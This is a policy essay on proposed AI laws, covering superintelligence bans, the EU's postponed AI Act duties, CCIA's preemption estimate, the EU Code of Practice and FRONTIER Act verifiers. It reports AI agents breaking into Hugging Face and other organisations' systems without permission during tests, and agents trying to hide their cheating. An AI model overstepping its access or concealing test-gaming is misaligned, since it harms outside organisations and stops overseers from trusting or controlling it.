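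An off switch helps only if somebody notices the danger in time and the company controls every copy of the model. A developer cannot shut down copies that other people run from stolen or published weights. Within those limits, an off switch offers useful protection for little effort, and there seems to be little reason for a company to run a system it cannot stop.

The most familiar limits are bans on particular uses of AI. The EU's AI Act has banned a short list of uses since February 2025, including scoring citizens by their social behaviour. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, goes further. According to the IPU's summary, it seeks flat prohibitions on what AI systems may be built to do, as well as on what people may use them for, and a binding international agreement to enforce them. A law against using AI to build biological weapons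 will not deter someone who is already willing to build one, so a useful red line has to forbid developers from releasing a model that can help. Someone then has to test the model for that ability before its release.

### When is a system superintelligent?

Prosecutors would have to prove that a system was superintelligent before a court could imprison anyone for building it, so the definition of superintelligence matters more in a ban than in a reporting law.

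Sanders and Casar changed their definition of superintelligence within three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of 3 September, covered any system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. In the release that accompanied the bill on 23 September, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the system must exceed human performance "across most domains". The first wording could arguably have outlawed products already on sale, since 2026 models match an ordinary adult at a wide range of written tasks. The second is narrower, but a court would still have to decide whether "human" means a typical adult or the best specialist, and how to count domains.

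Both versions offer an alternative test, which a system meets if it has sufficient capabilities to disempower humanity. Nobody can safely run an experiment to check this, so a court would have to rely on experts' predictions.

Crowell & Moring says the bill's criteria for superintelligence also include speeding up AI research and development, entering secured systems without authorisation, and continuing to operate when a human tries to shut the system down. These abilities do not appear in the sponsors' own definition of superintelligence, so they probably belong to the bill's separate ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's examples of such characteristics are the abilities to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans and modify the system's own functions.

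Crowell & Moring joins its criteria with "and", which literally means that all of them must be met. Casar's own statement suggests that one is enough. In the release that the Orlando Advocate carried, he said the bill would immediately halt certain dangerous capabilities and gave two separate examples: developing biochemical weapons, and AI replacing humans in building new AI.

Suppose one is enough. According to MeriTalk, OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems without permission, Claude models did the same to three organisations during tests, and Meta has admitted a similar break-in. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work, under human supervision. Even a coding assistant that saves an AI researcher an hour a day speeds up AI research. On deception, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (Axios, 2026) notes that the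 July agents tried to hide their cheating. Several of the leading models of 2026 would then be illegal, and the bill would amount to a ban on current frontier AI, although Casar says it would not pause all AI systems.

Developers might answer that the July agents ran with reduced safeguards and that the versions on sale refuse such requests. This is a weak defence if the law is based on what a model can do, because safeguards are easier to remove than abilities. The September summary would have ruled out this defence for superintelligence, because it included systems that someone could "easily" modify to qualify.

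If the ban applied only to systems that meet every criterion, a model that breaks into banks and designs its own successor would stay legal as long as it stopped when told to. The ban would cover few systems in use today, if any, and a developer could escape it by changing one trait. Getting a model to accept shutdown reliably would help, but it would not make the model safe in the hands of a criminal.

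Neither reading gives a sensible result, because the traits come in degrees. Nuclear law can control uranium and plutonium because inspectors can measure them. The nearest equivalent for AI is computing power, which the pause already uses, but it measures a model's size better than its danger. For a ban to work, legislators would have to specify how much speeding-up or deception is too much and who runs the test.

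Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced Britain's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, it covers systems that can seriously damage national security through their ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the human authorities. This definition avoids any comparison with human intelligence, but it could cover a narrow hacking tool that disables a police network while missing a far more intelligent system that nobody thinks will turn hostile. The bill would also move closer to the way nuclear controls work by letting the state monitor and restrict "precursors", which Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) describes as resources or inputs that could go into building superintelligence.

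More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the bill, but the government says it is not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Without the government's support, the bill has almost no chance of passing. The American bill's chances are little better. Like the FRONTIER Act, it lapses in January, and President Trump, who could veto any new version, told the UN in September that "We will only encourage superintelligence" (Common Dreams, *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*).

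### How far the industry agrees

Some of the people who build frontier AI want to slow down too. The letter "Pacing the Frontier" argued for this in July 2026, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, followed with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on 12 September. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic had committed to the first step on its own, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI had promised to match it.

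None of these steps would make any system illegal, and the companies have promised only one of them, the evaluators. Andrea Miotti runs ControlAI, the campaign group that drafted the British bill. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, he argues that slowing down does nothing about the threat, because the companies would still build superintelligence. He is right if superintelligence is uncontrollable in principle, but if researchers could learn to control it with more time, slowing down is valuable even without a ban.

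A few employees go further than their employers. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, backed the Sanders–Casar bill because superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, cites Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, as willing to support a pause if other companies and countries also paused, and Amodei as in favour of trying to slow down if other countries did. A federal law could meet the domestic part of these conditions by binding every company in the United States, but it could not meet the foreign part.

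### What opponents reply

Opponents first object that a ban would give up benefits. Casar himself speaks hopefully of medical breakthroughs. The permanent ban would leave ordinary medical AI alone, but the pause is broader. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, so the pause would stop work on nearly every new frontier model, including those that might speed up the search for medicines. The pause could also last a long time, since federal agencies often take more than a year to write a major rule and the agency responsible for this one would first have to hire its staff. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that shares the sponsors' worries, praised them to Roll Call for taking superintelligence seriously but asked for "a more measured approach".

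A second reply is that nobody could enforce a ban. According to an article summarised in Inside Telecom's *Banning Superintelligent AI Is a Terrible Idea*, superintelligence is an evolving body of knowledge, not a single product, and a government cannot outlaw knowledge. But training a frontier model currently takes huge data centres, scarce chips and a great deal of electricity. Only a handful of companies can afford these, so inspectors would know where to look. Enforcement would become more difficult as training methods improved, because legislators would have to keep lowering the computing threshold, and the ban would cover more and more harmless work.

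The hardest objection to answer is that stopping hands the lead to whoever continues. In March, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat who may chair the Senate Intelligence Committee next year, dismissed a moratorium as "idiocy" that "simply means China's going to move quicker". Ban supporters partly agree. ControlAI's *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* makes the same objection to a domestic ban on data centres, calling it "unilateral disarmament". Miotti accepts that a national law does not solve the problem of superintelligence developed elsewhere, according to Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi*. Both the British and American bills would therefore oblige their governments to seek an international ban.

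Supporters add that nobody can win a race to build something uncontrollable. That argument holds for superintelligence if they are right about the danger, but not for the pause, which would also stop models that are useful, controllable and of military value. Legislators could avoid Warner's objection by writing a pause that begins only when named countries adopt the same one. Hassabis and Amodei have more or less said that they would accept such terms. But the starting date would then depend on China's government.

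## The case for restraint in favour of innovation

Opponents of the Sanders–Casar pause object that it would stop useful research along with dangerous research. Supporters of legislative restraint raise a similar objection to much milder laws, and want legislators to add AI-specific rules only where they find a real gap in existing law.

### What delay costs

Delay also harms people, but nobody can identify them. If a regulator approves a medicine that kills 50 people, journalists find the families and legislators hold hearings. If the regulator spends two extra years reviewing a medicine that would have saved 5,000 lives a year, 10,000 people die and their relatives never learn that it could have saved them. Officials who want to avoid blame therefore have a reason to be too cautious.

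The economist Sam Peltzman made this case against American drug law in 1973. He found that after Congress began to require proof of effectiveness in 1962, companies introduced fewer than half as many new medicines each year as before. He concluded that patients lost more from having fewer new medicines than they gained from being protected against useless ones. Critics replied that the decline had begun before the law changed.

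Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, a research institute, applied similar reasoning to self-driving cars in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared allowing the cars on the road once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. In some of their scenarios, waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths over several decades. That result depends on the big assumption that the public would keep accepting the cars after fatal crashes.

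Early rules can also entrench mistakes. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the proposal had no specific duties for general-purpose models. Legislators added them while the Act was still being negotiated. A law already in force is harder to correct, because companies that have paid to comply with it may oppose exempting their rivals.

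Compliance costs burden small firms most. Suppose documenting and testing a recruitment tool costs any firm €200,000. That is 10% of annual revenue for a firm with €2 million in sales, and 0.001% for one with €20 billion. The large firm may even welcome the rule because it puts smaller competitors at a disadvantage.

Existing law covers a good deal of what AI does. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal used the ordinary law of negligent misrepresentation to order Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares. Where an old law has a gap, legislators can amend it. Colombia did this in July 2025 by strengthening the penalties for identity fraud that uses AI, according to *Lawmaking and Oversight*, a handout on parliamentary practice.

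The attack on Hugging Face is harder to address under existing law. Breaking into a computer is a crime in most countries, but the offence usually requires intent, and the agents acted without human direction. Hugging Face could sue for negligence, but negligence law does not oblige a developer to report a model that escapes and hurts nobody. The argument for relying on existing law is therefore much stronger for chatbots and recruitment tools than for frontier AI.

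### Who holds the view

In its non-binding National Policy Framework for AI, published on 20 March 2026, the White House asks Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", Broadband Breakfast reports. The White House also warns against vague standards, open-ended liability and differing state rules, while giving priority to child safety, according to *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Crossan, Franco and Serafino, 2026). Unlike earlier White House documents on AI, the framework explicitly calls on Congress to legislate, according to CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*. The administration needs a statute because it cannot displace state laws by executive order alone.

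The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that lobbies for Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google according to CFO Dive, also wants one national rulebook. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that its president, Matt Schruers, described a problem with separate state laws at a panel on 1 December. He gave the example of laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data needed to do so. Schruers said that such inconsistencies cost small businesses most and may lead some services to leave a state.

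Most supporters of restraint want some law. In Americans for Prosperity's *Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026), several free-market groups ask for a temporary federal framework while Congress works on a "comprehensive, durable national approach".

### Japan's AI Promotion Act

In May 2025 Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act, which imposes almost no enforceable duties on companies. The government had signalled a preference for strong regulation in early 2024, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. By the time the Act passed, the government's aim was to make Japan the "friendliest country" in which to develop and use AI, in the words of the Cabinet Office's *Outline of the Act on Promotion of Research and Development*.

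The Act has 28 articles, which Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025) gives in English. The main ones work as follows:

- Article 3 sets the principles. The state promotes AI for the sake of economic growth, international competitiveness and national security, and ensures transparency because misuse could lead to crime, leaks of personal data and copyright infringement.
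- Articles 11 and 12 commit the government to supporting research and to sharing large computing facilities and datasets.
- Article 13 tells the government to write guidelines that follow international norms.
- Article 16 tells it to study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, and to give companies guidance and advice.
- Article 7 says that businesses "must cooperate" with the government's measures.
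- Articles 18 to 24 create a headquarters, with the prime minister as chair and every other minister as a member, which drafts a national AI plan.

The Act contains no fines, licences, computing thresholds or deadlines for reporting incidents. If a Japanese laboratory's AI agents broke into another company, the government could study the case and advise the laboratory, but it could not use the Act to fine the laboratory for refusing to cooperate. Informal guidance has a long history in Japan, and domestic companies may well follow it. It is less clear whether a foreign frontier developer would. Chambers and Partners' *AI Regulation in Japan* reports that discussions in the Diet indicated that the Act should apply to foreign firms.

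The Act also leaves the Diet little to do. The cabinet approves the national plan, and the Act requires neither a vote in the Diet nor a report to it. The government also reviews how well the Act is working. Legislators can still ask questions and pass a stricter law later, but they set themselves no deadline for revisiting the matter.

### Sandboxes, sunset clauses and exemptions

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial under relaxed rules. Under the EU's AI Act, a company agrees a plan with the regulator covering what it will test, for how long and with what safeguards. The regulator supervises the trial and can stop it if serious risks appear. At the end, the regulator writes a report that the company can use to show that it complies with the law. A company that follows the plan in good faith faces no administrative fines, but it remains liable for any damage to other people. Lithuania's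 parliament approved one of the EU's first AI sandboxes in January 2025, according to *Lawmaking and Oversight*.

Some evidence on sandboxes comes from Britain, where the financial regulator has run one since 2016. Giulio Cornelli and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements found that financial technology firms that entered it later raised about 15% more capital than firms that did not. The regulator chose the entrants, so some of the difference may be because it picked promising firms. A sandbox also has to contain the trial, which is easy for a payment app with 500 customers but can be harder for AI agents. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face during a test that the company believed was isolated.

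A sunset clause ends a law, or part of it, on a set date unless the legislature renews it. It suits a technology that changes quickly, because legislators have to look at the evidence before they vote again. But a deadlocked legislature can let a useful law lapse. An American law that encouraged companies to share information about cyberattacks had support in both parties, yet it expired on 30 September 2025 during a budget dispute, and Congress took six weeks to revive it.

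Exemptions for small firms address the complaint about fixed costs, but they give firms just below the limit a reason not to grow. In France, many labour rules start at 50 employees. Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen found that the share of firms that innovate drops sharply just below that threshold. They estimated that the rules reduce innovation across the French economy by about 5.4%. A threshold in an AI law could have a similar effect, especially if crossing it brings many duties at once.

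### The EU postpones its own rules

The fourth tool is postponement. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems cover AI that companies and authorities use in decisions about jobs, credit or education, for example, as well as AI that performs a safety function in products such as medical devices. Most of these rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that took effect on 27 July, postponed them and changed several other provisions.

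| Subject | AI Act as passed in 2024 | After the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | Duties from 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | From 2 August 2027 | From 2 August 2028 |
| Staff understanding of AI | Companies must ensure a sufficient level | Companies must take measures to support it |
| Relief for small firms | Small and medium-sized firms | Also "small mid-caps", the next size up |
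| National sandboxes | By August 2026 | By August 2027 |
| AI that makes sexual images of people without consent | No express ban | Banned |

The official reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies were supposed to use to show compliance were late, as were many of the national authorities. According to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), this made the burden of compliance "heavier than expected". The Commission had proposed to start the duties six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards or other support tools were available, with the dates in the table as the latest possible. The final law made these latest dates the fixed start dates, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes. Every company therefore got the longest delay the proposal allowed, which is what CCIA's European branch had asked for. Fixed dates are easier to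 plan for, but if the standards are late again, the Parliament will face the same choice in 2027.

The Parliament approved the package on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Pisonero Hernández's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reports that Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR), said in the previous day's debate that his group would abstain because the text did too little to simplify the rules or support AI. The ECR Group's *ECR backs AI Omnibus but warns* quotes his earlier call for the Parliament to "remove obligations that cannot be implemented in practice". The liberal Renew group and two groups further to the right also wanted more simplification. One of those two, Patriots for Europe, moved to reject the whole deal, but the motion failed. If it had passed, the original duties would probably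 have applied in August.

The Greens and the Left welcomed the ban on sexual images but argued that the AI Act had not needed reopening and that the EU had "yielded to blackmail". Critics in the civil liberties committee spoke of a "deregulation initiative", according to heise online's *Digital "Omnibus"*. The European consumer organisation BEUC also objected to the delay. A person rejected by a recruitment system will not have the Act's protection until December 2027, instead of August 2026, and companies that prepared on time have gained little from doing so.

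The Commission estimated that the proposal would save up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing from the Parliament's research service. That is less than €1 for each person in the EU. More than half of the saving, €222.75 million, would come from ending companies' duty to ensure that their staff understand AI. The final law softened that duty instead of ending it, so the actual saving should be smaller. Extending relief to small mid-caps would save €2.5 million. The Commission did not carry out a separate impact assessment because it considered the changes technical.

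The case for postponement was still fairly good, because it is wasteful to make companies guess what a missing standard will require. But the missing standards and authorities are evidence that the EU set itself a bad timetable, and legislators can learn little from them about whether the duties are worth their cost.

### CCIA's $600 billion

The best-known American figure for the cost of regulation comes from CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025). Trevor Wagener, its chief economist, estimated that displacing state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Of this, $39 billion comes from cheaper contracts and $561 billion from extra tax revenue. He calculated the tax revenue in three steps:

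1. He took a forecast by the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI will raise American GDP by 1.5% by 2035.
2. He spread the gain evenly, adding about 0.15% of GDP each year from 2026, which comes to roughly $3.2 trillion over ten years.
3. He multiplied the total by 17.3%, the share of GDP that federal revenue has averaged in the past.

CCIA's estimate rests on a weak comparison. Its table counts all of AI's expected gain in GDP with preemption and none of it in GDP without preemption. The estimate therefore assumes that AI will add nothing to the economy before 2036 unless Congress displaces state laws. In its text, CCIA says only that "most" of the benefits would come later, and it offers no measurement to support even that.

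For federal contractors, CCIA makes the much milder assumption that uniform rules would raise AI adoption by 20%. If this held across the whole economy, and the gain rose in proportion to adoption, five sixths of the gain would arrive without preemption.

| Share of AI's gain that depends on preemption | Extra federal tax revenue, 2026–2035 |
|---|---|
| 100%, as in CCIA's table | $561 billion |
| 50% | $281 billion |
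| 17%, if preemption raises adoption by 20% | $94 billion |
| 5% | $28 billion |

Other forecasts also suggest that 100% is far too high. In February 2026, when Congress had displaced no state AI laws, the Congressional Budget Office forecast that AI would add 0.1 percentage points to annual productivity growth over the next decade, according to Third Way's *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget*. Penn Wharton estimated that AI as a whole could reduce federal deficits by $400 billion between 2026 and 2035, according to Knowledge at Wharton, but called it premature to project the effect on the budget. CCIA thus attributes a larger budget benefit to preemption alone than its own source attributes to AI as a whole. Timing may explain part of the difference, because Penn Wharton expects the strongest growth in the early 2030s, while CCIA spreads the growth evenly and so counts more of it sooner.

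Six months earlier, CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025) had put the saving at up to $269 billion, using a different growth forecast. Both versions also leave out any benefit from the state laws, such as preventing fraud or accidents. CCIA has not shown that conflicting state laws cost anywhere near $600 billion, though they surely cost something, and $94 billion would be a lot of money.

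### What regulation did elsewhere

Better evidence comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared after the law took effect, and the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Many of the lost apps had few users, but developers cannot tell in advance which apps will succeed, so when they launch fewer apps, fewer succeed. Using a model of the market, the researchers estimated that the law would reduce app use and consumers' benefit from apps by about a third in the long run.

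The law affected apps worldwide, so the study had no unaffected group of similar apps for comparison, and other changes in the app store could explain part of the drop. The estimate also does not include the value of privacy, which the law was meant to protect.

Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tested the claim that regulation entrenches large firms by tracking which outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics companies, websites used before and after the GDPR. A week after the law took effect, websites used 15% fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU. They dropped small suppliers more often than large ones, so concentration in the supplier market rose by 17%, and Google and Facebook gained share. Most of the change had faded by the end of 2018, though it lasted in advertising.

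These studies give legislators good reason to be careful with rules that cover thousands of firms, as the EU's high-risk duties do. They provide much less evidence about the effects of frontier laws. The GDPR applies to almost anyone who handles personal data, including a student with a free app, whereas California's heavier duties apply only to frontier developers above its revenue threshold, which are large enough to write safety plans and report incidents without going out of business.

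### Can safety rules enlarge a market?

Supporters of regulation reply that people buy more of a product when they trust it. Karin Väyrynen and colleagues, cited by Niestadt, suggest that the AI Act could increase public trust and give companies the legal clarity to innovate with more confidence. This is still a prediction, because most of the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems do not yet apply.

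The aviation industry itself pressed for the Air Commerce Act of 1926, which brought federal licensing of pilots and inspection of aircraft to the United States. Its leaders believed that flying would never become a large business while the public thought it unsafe. Air travel then grew enormously, but engines, navigation and aircraft design improved at the same time, so nobody can say how much of the growth came from the law. Severin Borenstein and Martin Zimmerman found in 1988 that a serious accident cost an airline about 1% of its stock market value on average. Before 1978, while the government still controlled fares and routes, passengers hardly reacted to accidents, perhaps because they trusted the safety regulator or took little notice.

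The evidence from medicine is stronger. In a 2020 study, Matthew Grennan and Robert Town compared the American and European markets for coronary stents, small tubes that hold an artery open. Europe required less testing, so patients there got new stents earlier, but doctors knew less about how well the stents worked. Testing raises costs and delays sales, but it reduces the risk of choosing a bad product. In their model, the American standard came close to the best balance, and Europe would have benefited from more testing.

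Requiring more testing does not always make products safer. Parker Rogers studied what happened when the US Food and Drug Administration moved some types of medical device into a less strict category. Innovation increased, especially among small and inexperienced firms, and serious injuries did not measurably rise. For some devices they fell, possibly because the manufacturers became easier to sue and took more care.

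For AI, the trust argument is strongest for products that can be tested but that buyers cannot judge for themselves, such as software that reads medical scans. A certificate for a frontier model would be less informative to buyers until there is an agreed safety test to base it on. Customers' trust also does not protect outsiders such as Hugging Face.

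## The case for setting goals in law and leaving the detail to others

Few legislators could write a safety test for frontier models that buyers or inspectors could rely on. Supporters of delegation would have legislators set the goal and leave the test to specialists. In its July statement on the FRONTIER Act, Fathom (2026) argued that there is no point in writing perfect rules and freezing them, because AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law.

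### Why legislatures delegate, and what they risk

The usual reason for delegating the detail is expertise. A legislature can decide that a model must not help a novice make a pathogen, but biologists are needed to write the questions that test whether it can. Delegation can also be faster, because a testing body can replace an outdated method in weeks, while a bill must pass two chambers in many countries. A specialist body can also apply the same interpretation to every company and keep to it after an election.

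Legislators also have to trust the agency they delegate to. David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran, in *Delegating Powers* (1999), found that Congress gave agencies more discretion over technically complex subjects, and less when the president came from the other party. Democrats in the next Congress will face both conditions, since any AI agency they empower in 2027 will answer to President Trump.

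The body may drift from the goal because its staff or a new minister have other priorities. It may also come to serve the companies it regulates, which economists call capture. This can happen without corruption, because companies have most of the information and can pay people to attend every meeting. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, and a House committee found that the arrangement had built-in conflicts of interest. Congress tightened the arrangement in 2020 but kept it, and the agency could hardly have replaced all of Boeing's engineers with its own.

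In the United States, a vague goal also gives power to judges. Until 2024, courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, but the Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Congress can still expressly tell an agency to fill in the detail, as the FRONTIER Act does by instructing a new Under Secretary of Commerce to set minimum requirements for developers' safety plans.

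### Five ways to delegate

Legislatures generally keep the most control over agency rules and the least over voluntary accords:

- Agency rules: a public agency writes binding rules, which the legislature can overturn. For example, the AI Kill Switch Act would give the Department of Homeland Security 90 days to write the detailed rules, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).
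- Technical standards: private standards bodies, whose committees consist largely of industry experts, write detailed specifications. Under the EU's AI Act, the law presumes that a company complies if it follows a standard that the Commission has recognised. The European Parliament can object to a standard but has no vote on it.
- Codes of practice: companies and other experts write down how to meet a legal duty. Signing is optional, but the duty isn't.
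- Licensed private verifiers: the government licenses private bodies, which check developers with methods of their own.
- Voluntary accords: companies make promises, usually to the executive, and no statute applies.

The order is only rough. A verifier with strict duties to report can be easier to control than a standards committee.

### The EU Code of Practice

The AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", but it does not specify how. It required the Commission's AI Office to help produce a code of practice by 2 May 2025. Nearly 1,000 participants, including developers, academics, civil society groups and copyright holders, joined the process when it opened in September 2024. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs wrote the drafts and took comments on each one. They included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje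 Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament.

Developers also had separate workshops with the chairs. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained in April 2025 that this gave the companies privileged access. It was sensible to consult the firms that would have to follow the code, but civil society groups had no equivalent way to make their case.

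The list of risks caused the biggest dispute. The first draft, in November 2024, included large-scale discrimination alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. The third draft, in March 2025, moved discrimination and other risks to fundamental rights to a separate list that companies could choose to consider. Yet the Act defines systemic risk to include serious effects on fundamental rights and on society as a whole.

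Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act, including Brando Benifei, had no vote on the code, so they protested in a letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. They called it "dangerous" and "undemocratic" for a code to narrow a text that the Parliament and the member governments had agreed on.

Making some of the risks optional reversed part of what the legislators had decided. The chairs could reply that researchers know better how to test a model for hacking skill than for its effect on democracy, and that other European laws already cover discrimination. Those are fair reasons to put some risks first, but the legislators had already decided that the others counted too.

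The final code, published on 10 July 2025, partly met the objection. Signatories must consider risks to fundamental rights when they identify a model's systemic risks, but the code requires a full assessment in every case for only four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The code was ten weeks late, and developers had 23 days to read it before their duties began. Most leading developers signed. Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went beyond the Act. Meta must still meet every duty in the Act and show in some other way that it complies.

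### Licensed private verifiers

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed licensed verification in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), which developed an idea they first published in 2019. In their scheme, the government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators. Each developer must hire one of these regulators, which compete to find better and cheaper methods. A regulator loses its licence if its clients miss the government's targets.

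The FRONTIER Act applies a version of this scheme to the largest developers. Under the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, a new model from one of them would go through the following steps:

1. A would-be verifier sends the Under Secretary a plan that covers its tests, its staff and how it will keep its methods up to date. The Under Secretary can license it only after finding that it is independent of the AI industry and that its plan is adequate.
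2. The developer chooses a licensed verifier and gives it access to staff, systems and unredacted records.
3. The verifier sends its report to the developer and the government at the same time.
4. The developer has 14 days to describe what it will fix, and the verifier then has seven days to state whether that is enough. By day 30 the developer must send this opinion to the Under Secretary and publish a redacted version of the report.
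5. If the model later shows new abilities that invalidate the verifier's conclusions, the verifier must report again within seven days of deciding so. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who can issue an emergency order.

The verifier can recommend corrections but not order them. This frustrates supporters of stronger rules, but it probably helps the bill withstand a legal challenge. In June 2025 the Supreme Court allowed a private company to help run a federal telephone subsidy because the company advised a public agency that made the decisions.

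The bill delegates value judgments as well as technical detail. A verifier has to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and testing cannot determine how many lives a medical advance is worth risking. Two competent verifiers could agree on every test result and still reach opposite conclusions. The Under Secretary's regulations could reduce such disagreement, but the bill does not specify how the Under Secretary should weigh benefits against risk.

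The scheme would also start slowly. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the regulations. Developers would have a year from the first licence to hire a verifier, who would have up to six months to report. The first report could therefore arrive two years after the bill became law, plus the time taken to license the first verifier. The bill sets no deadline for granting a licence, so an administration opposed to verification could prevent it by licensing nobody.

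### Who pays, and who is liable

| | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves the checker | Under Secretary of Commerce licenses verifiers | Government Operations Agency designates verifiers | The same agency registers AI auditors |
| Who has to hire one | Developers in the top tier | Nobody | Nobody, but only registered auditors may do the audits it covers |
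| Who pays | The developer, in practice | The company may pay a market rate | Whoever buys the audit; auditors pay a registration fee |
| Who can withdraw approval | Under Secretary | The agency | The agency |
| Who is liable for harm | The developer, under ordinary law; the verifier is almost immune after a catastrophe | Ordinary law applies | Ordinary law applies; the agency can refer violations to the state attorney general |

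The FRONTIER Act would give verifiers very broad immunity. If a verifier carelessly approved a model that then caused $10 billion of property damage, nobody could sue the verifier for that damage. People with serious injuries, or the families of the dead, could sue only for wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. The immunity applies only to catastrophes as the bill defines them, so the verifier might still face an ordinary negligence claim over a $10 million loss.

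Without some protection, few firms could get insurance, and perhaps nobody would take the work. But the bill doesn't fine verifiers either, even for knowingly misleading the government, which is a crime under other federal law. The main penalty is losing the licence, which the Under Secretary must revoke if, for example, a verifier's methods become obsolete or the models it approved turn out not to have been safe enough. In the second case, a verifier can keep its licence if it identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer ignored.

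California's two laws, which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, are much gentler. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes SB 813 as a "voluntary flexible framework". The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how to designate verifiers and when to suspend or drop them. A verifier's pay may not depend on its findings.

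The 2025 version of SB 813 offered approved developers a defence against some injury lawsuits. By January 2026 the bill would have created a state AI commission. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom as the group that proposed the bill. The final law contains neither the defence nor the commission. Courts can consider an audit but need not treat it as decisive, so developers get little legal benefit from hiring a verifier and would do so mainly to reassure customers or insurers.

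From January 2029, AB 1405 requires auditors to join a public register before selling any audit the law covers, and it lets people report misconduct by registered auditors, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Earlier drafts barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit, but the summary of the final version mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting such a job during the audit. An auditor could apparently finish a favourable report and then immediately ask the client for a job.

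### Credit rating agencies as a test

The same incentives have caused trouble in finance. Since the 1970s, companies that issue bonds have paid agencies such as Moody's to rate them, while American regulators relied on ratings from agencies they recognised. An issuer that expected a poor rating from one agency could go to another. The official Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that agencies eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's had given its top rating in 2006. Both the payment arrangement and bad forecasts of house prices contributed to this failure.

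A verifier under the FRONTIER Act would have even fewer possible customers. If six developers reached the top tier and three verifiers shared them equally, each verifier would have two clients, and losing one would halve its revenue from this work. The bill does not stop a developer from replacing a strict verifier with a lenient one. Under the bill, auditors who check whether a company followed its safety plan cannot accept pay that depends on the result, but the bill leaves the equivalent rule for verifiers to the Under Secretary.

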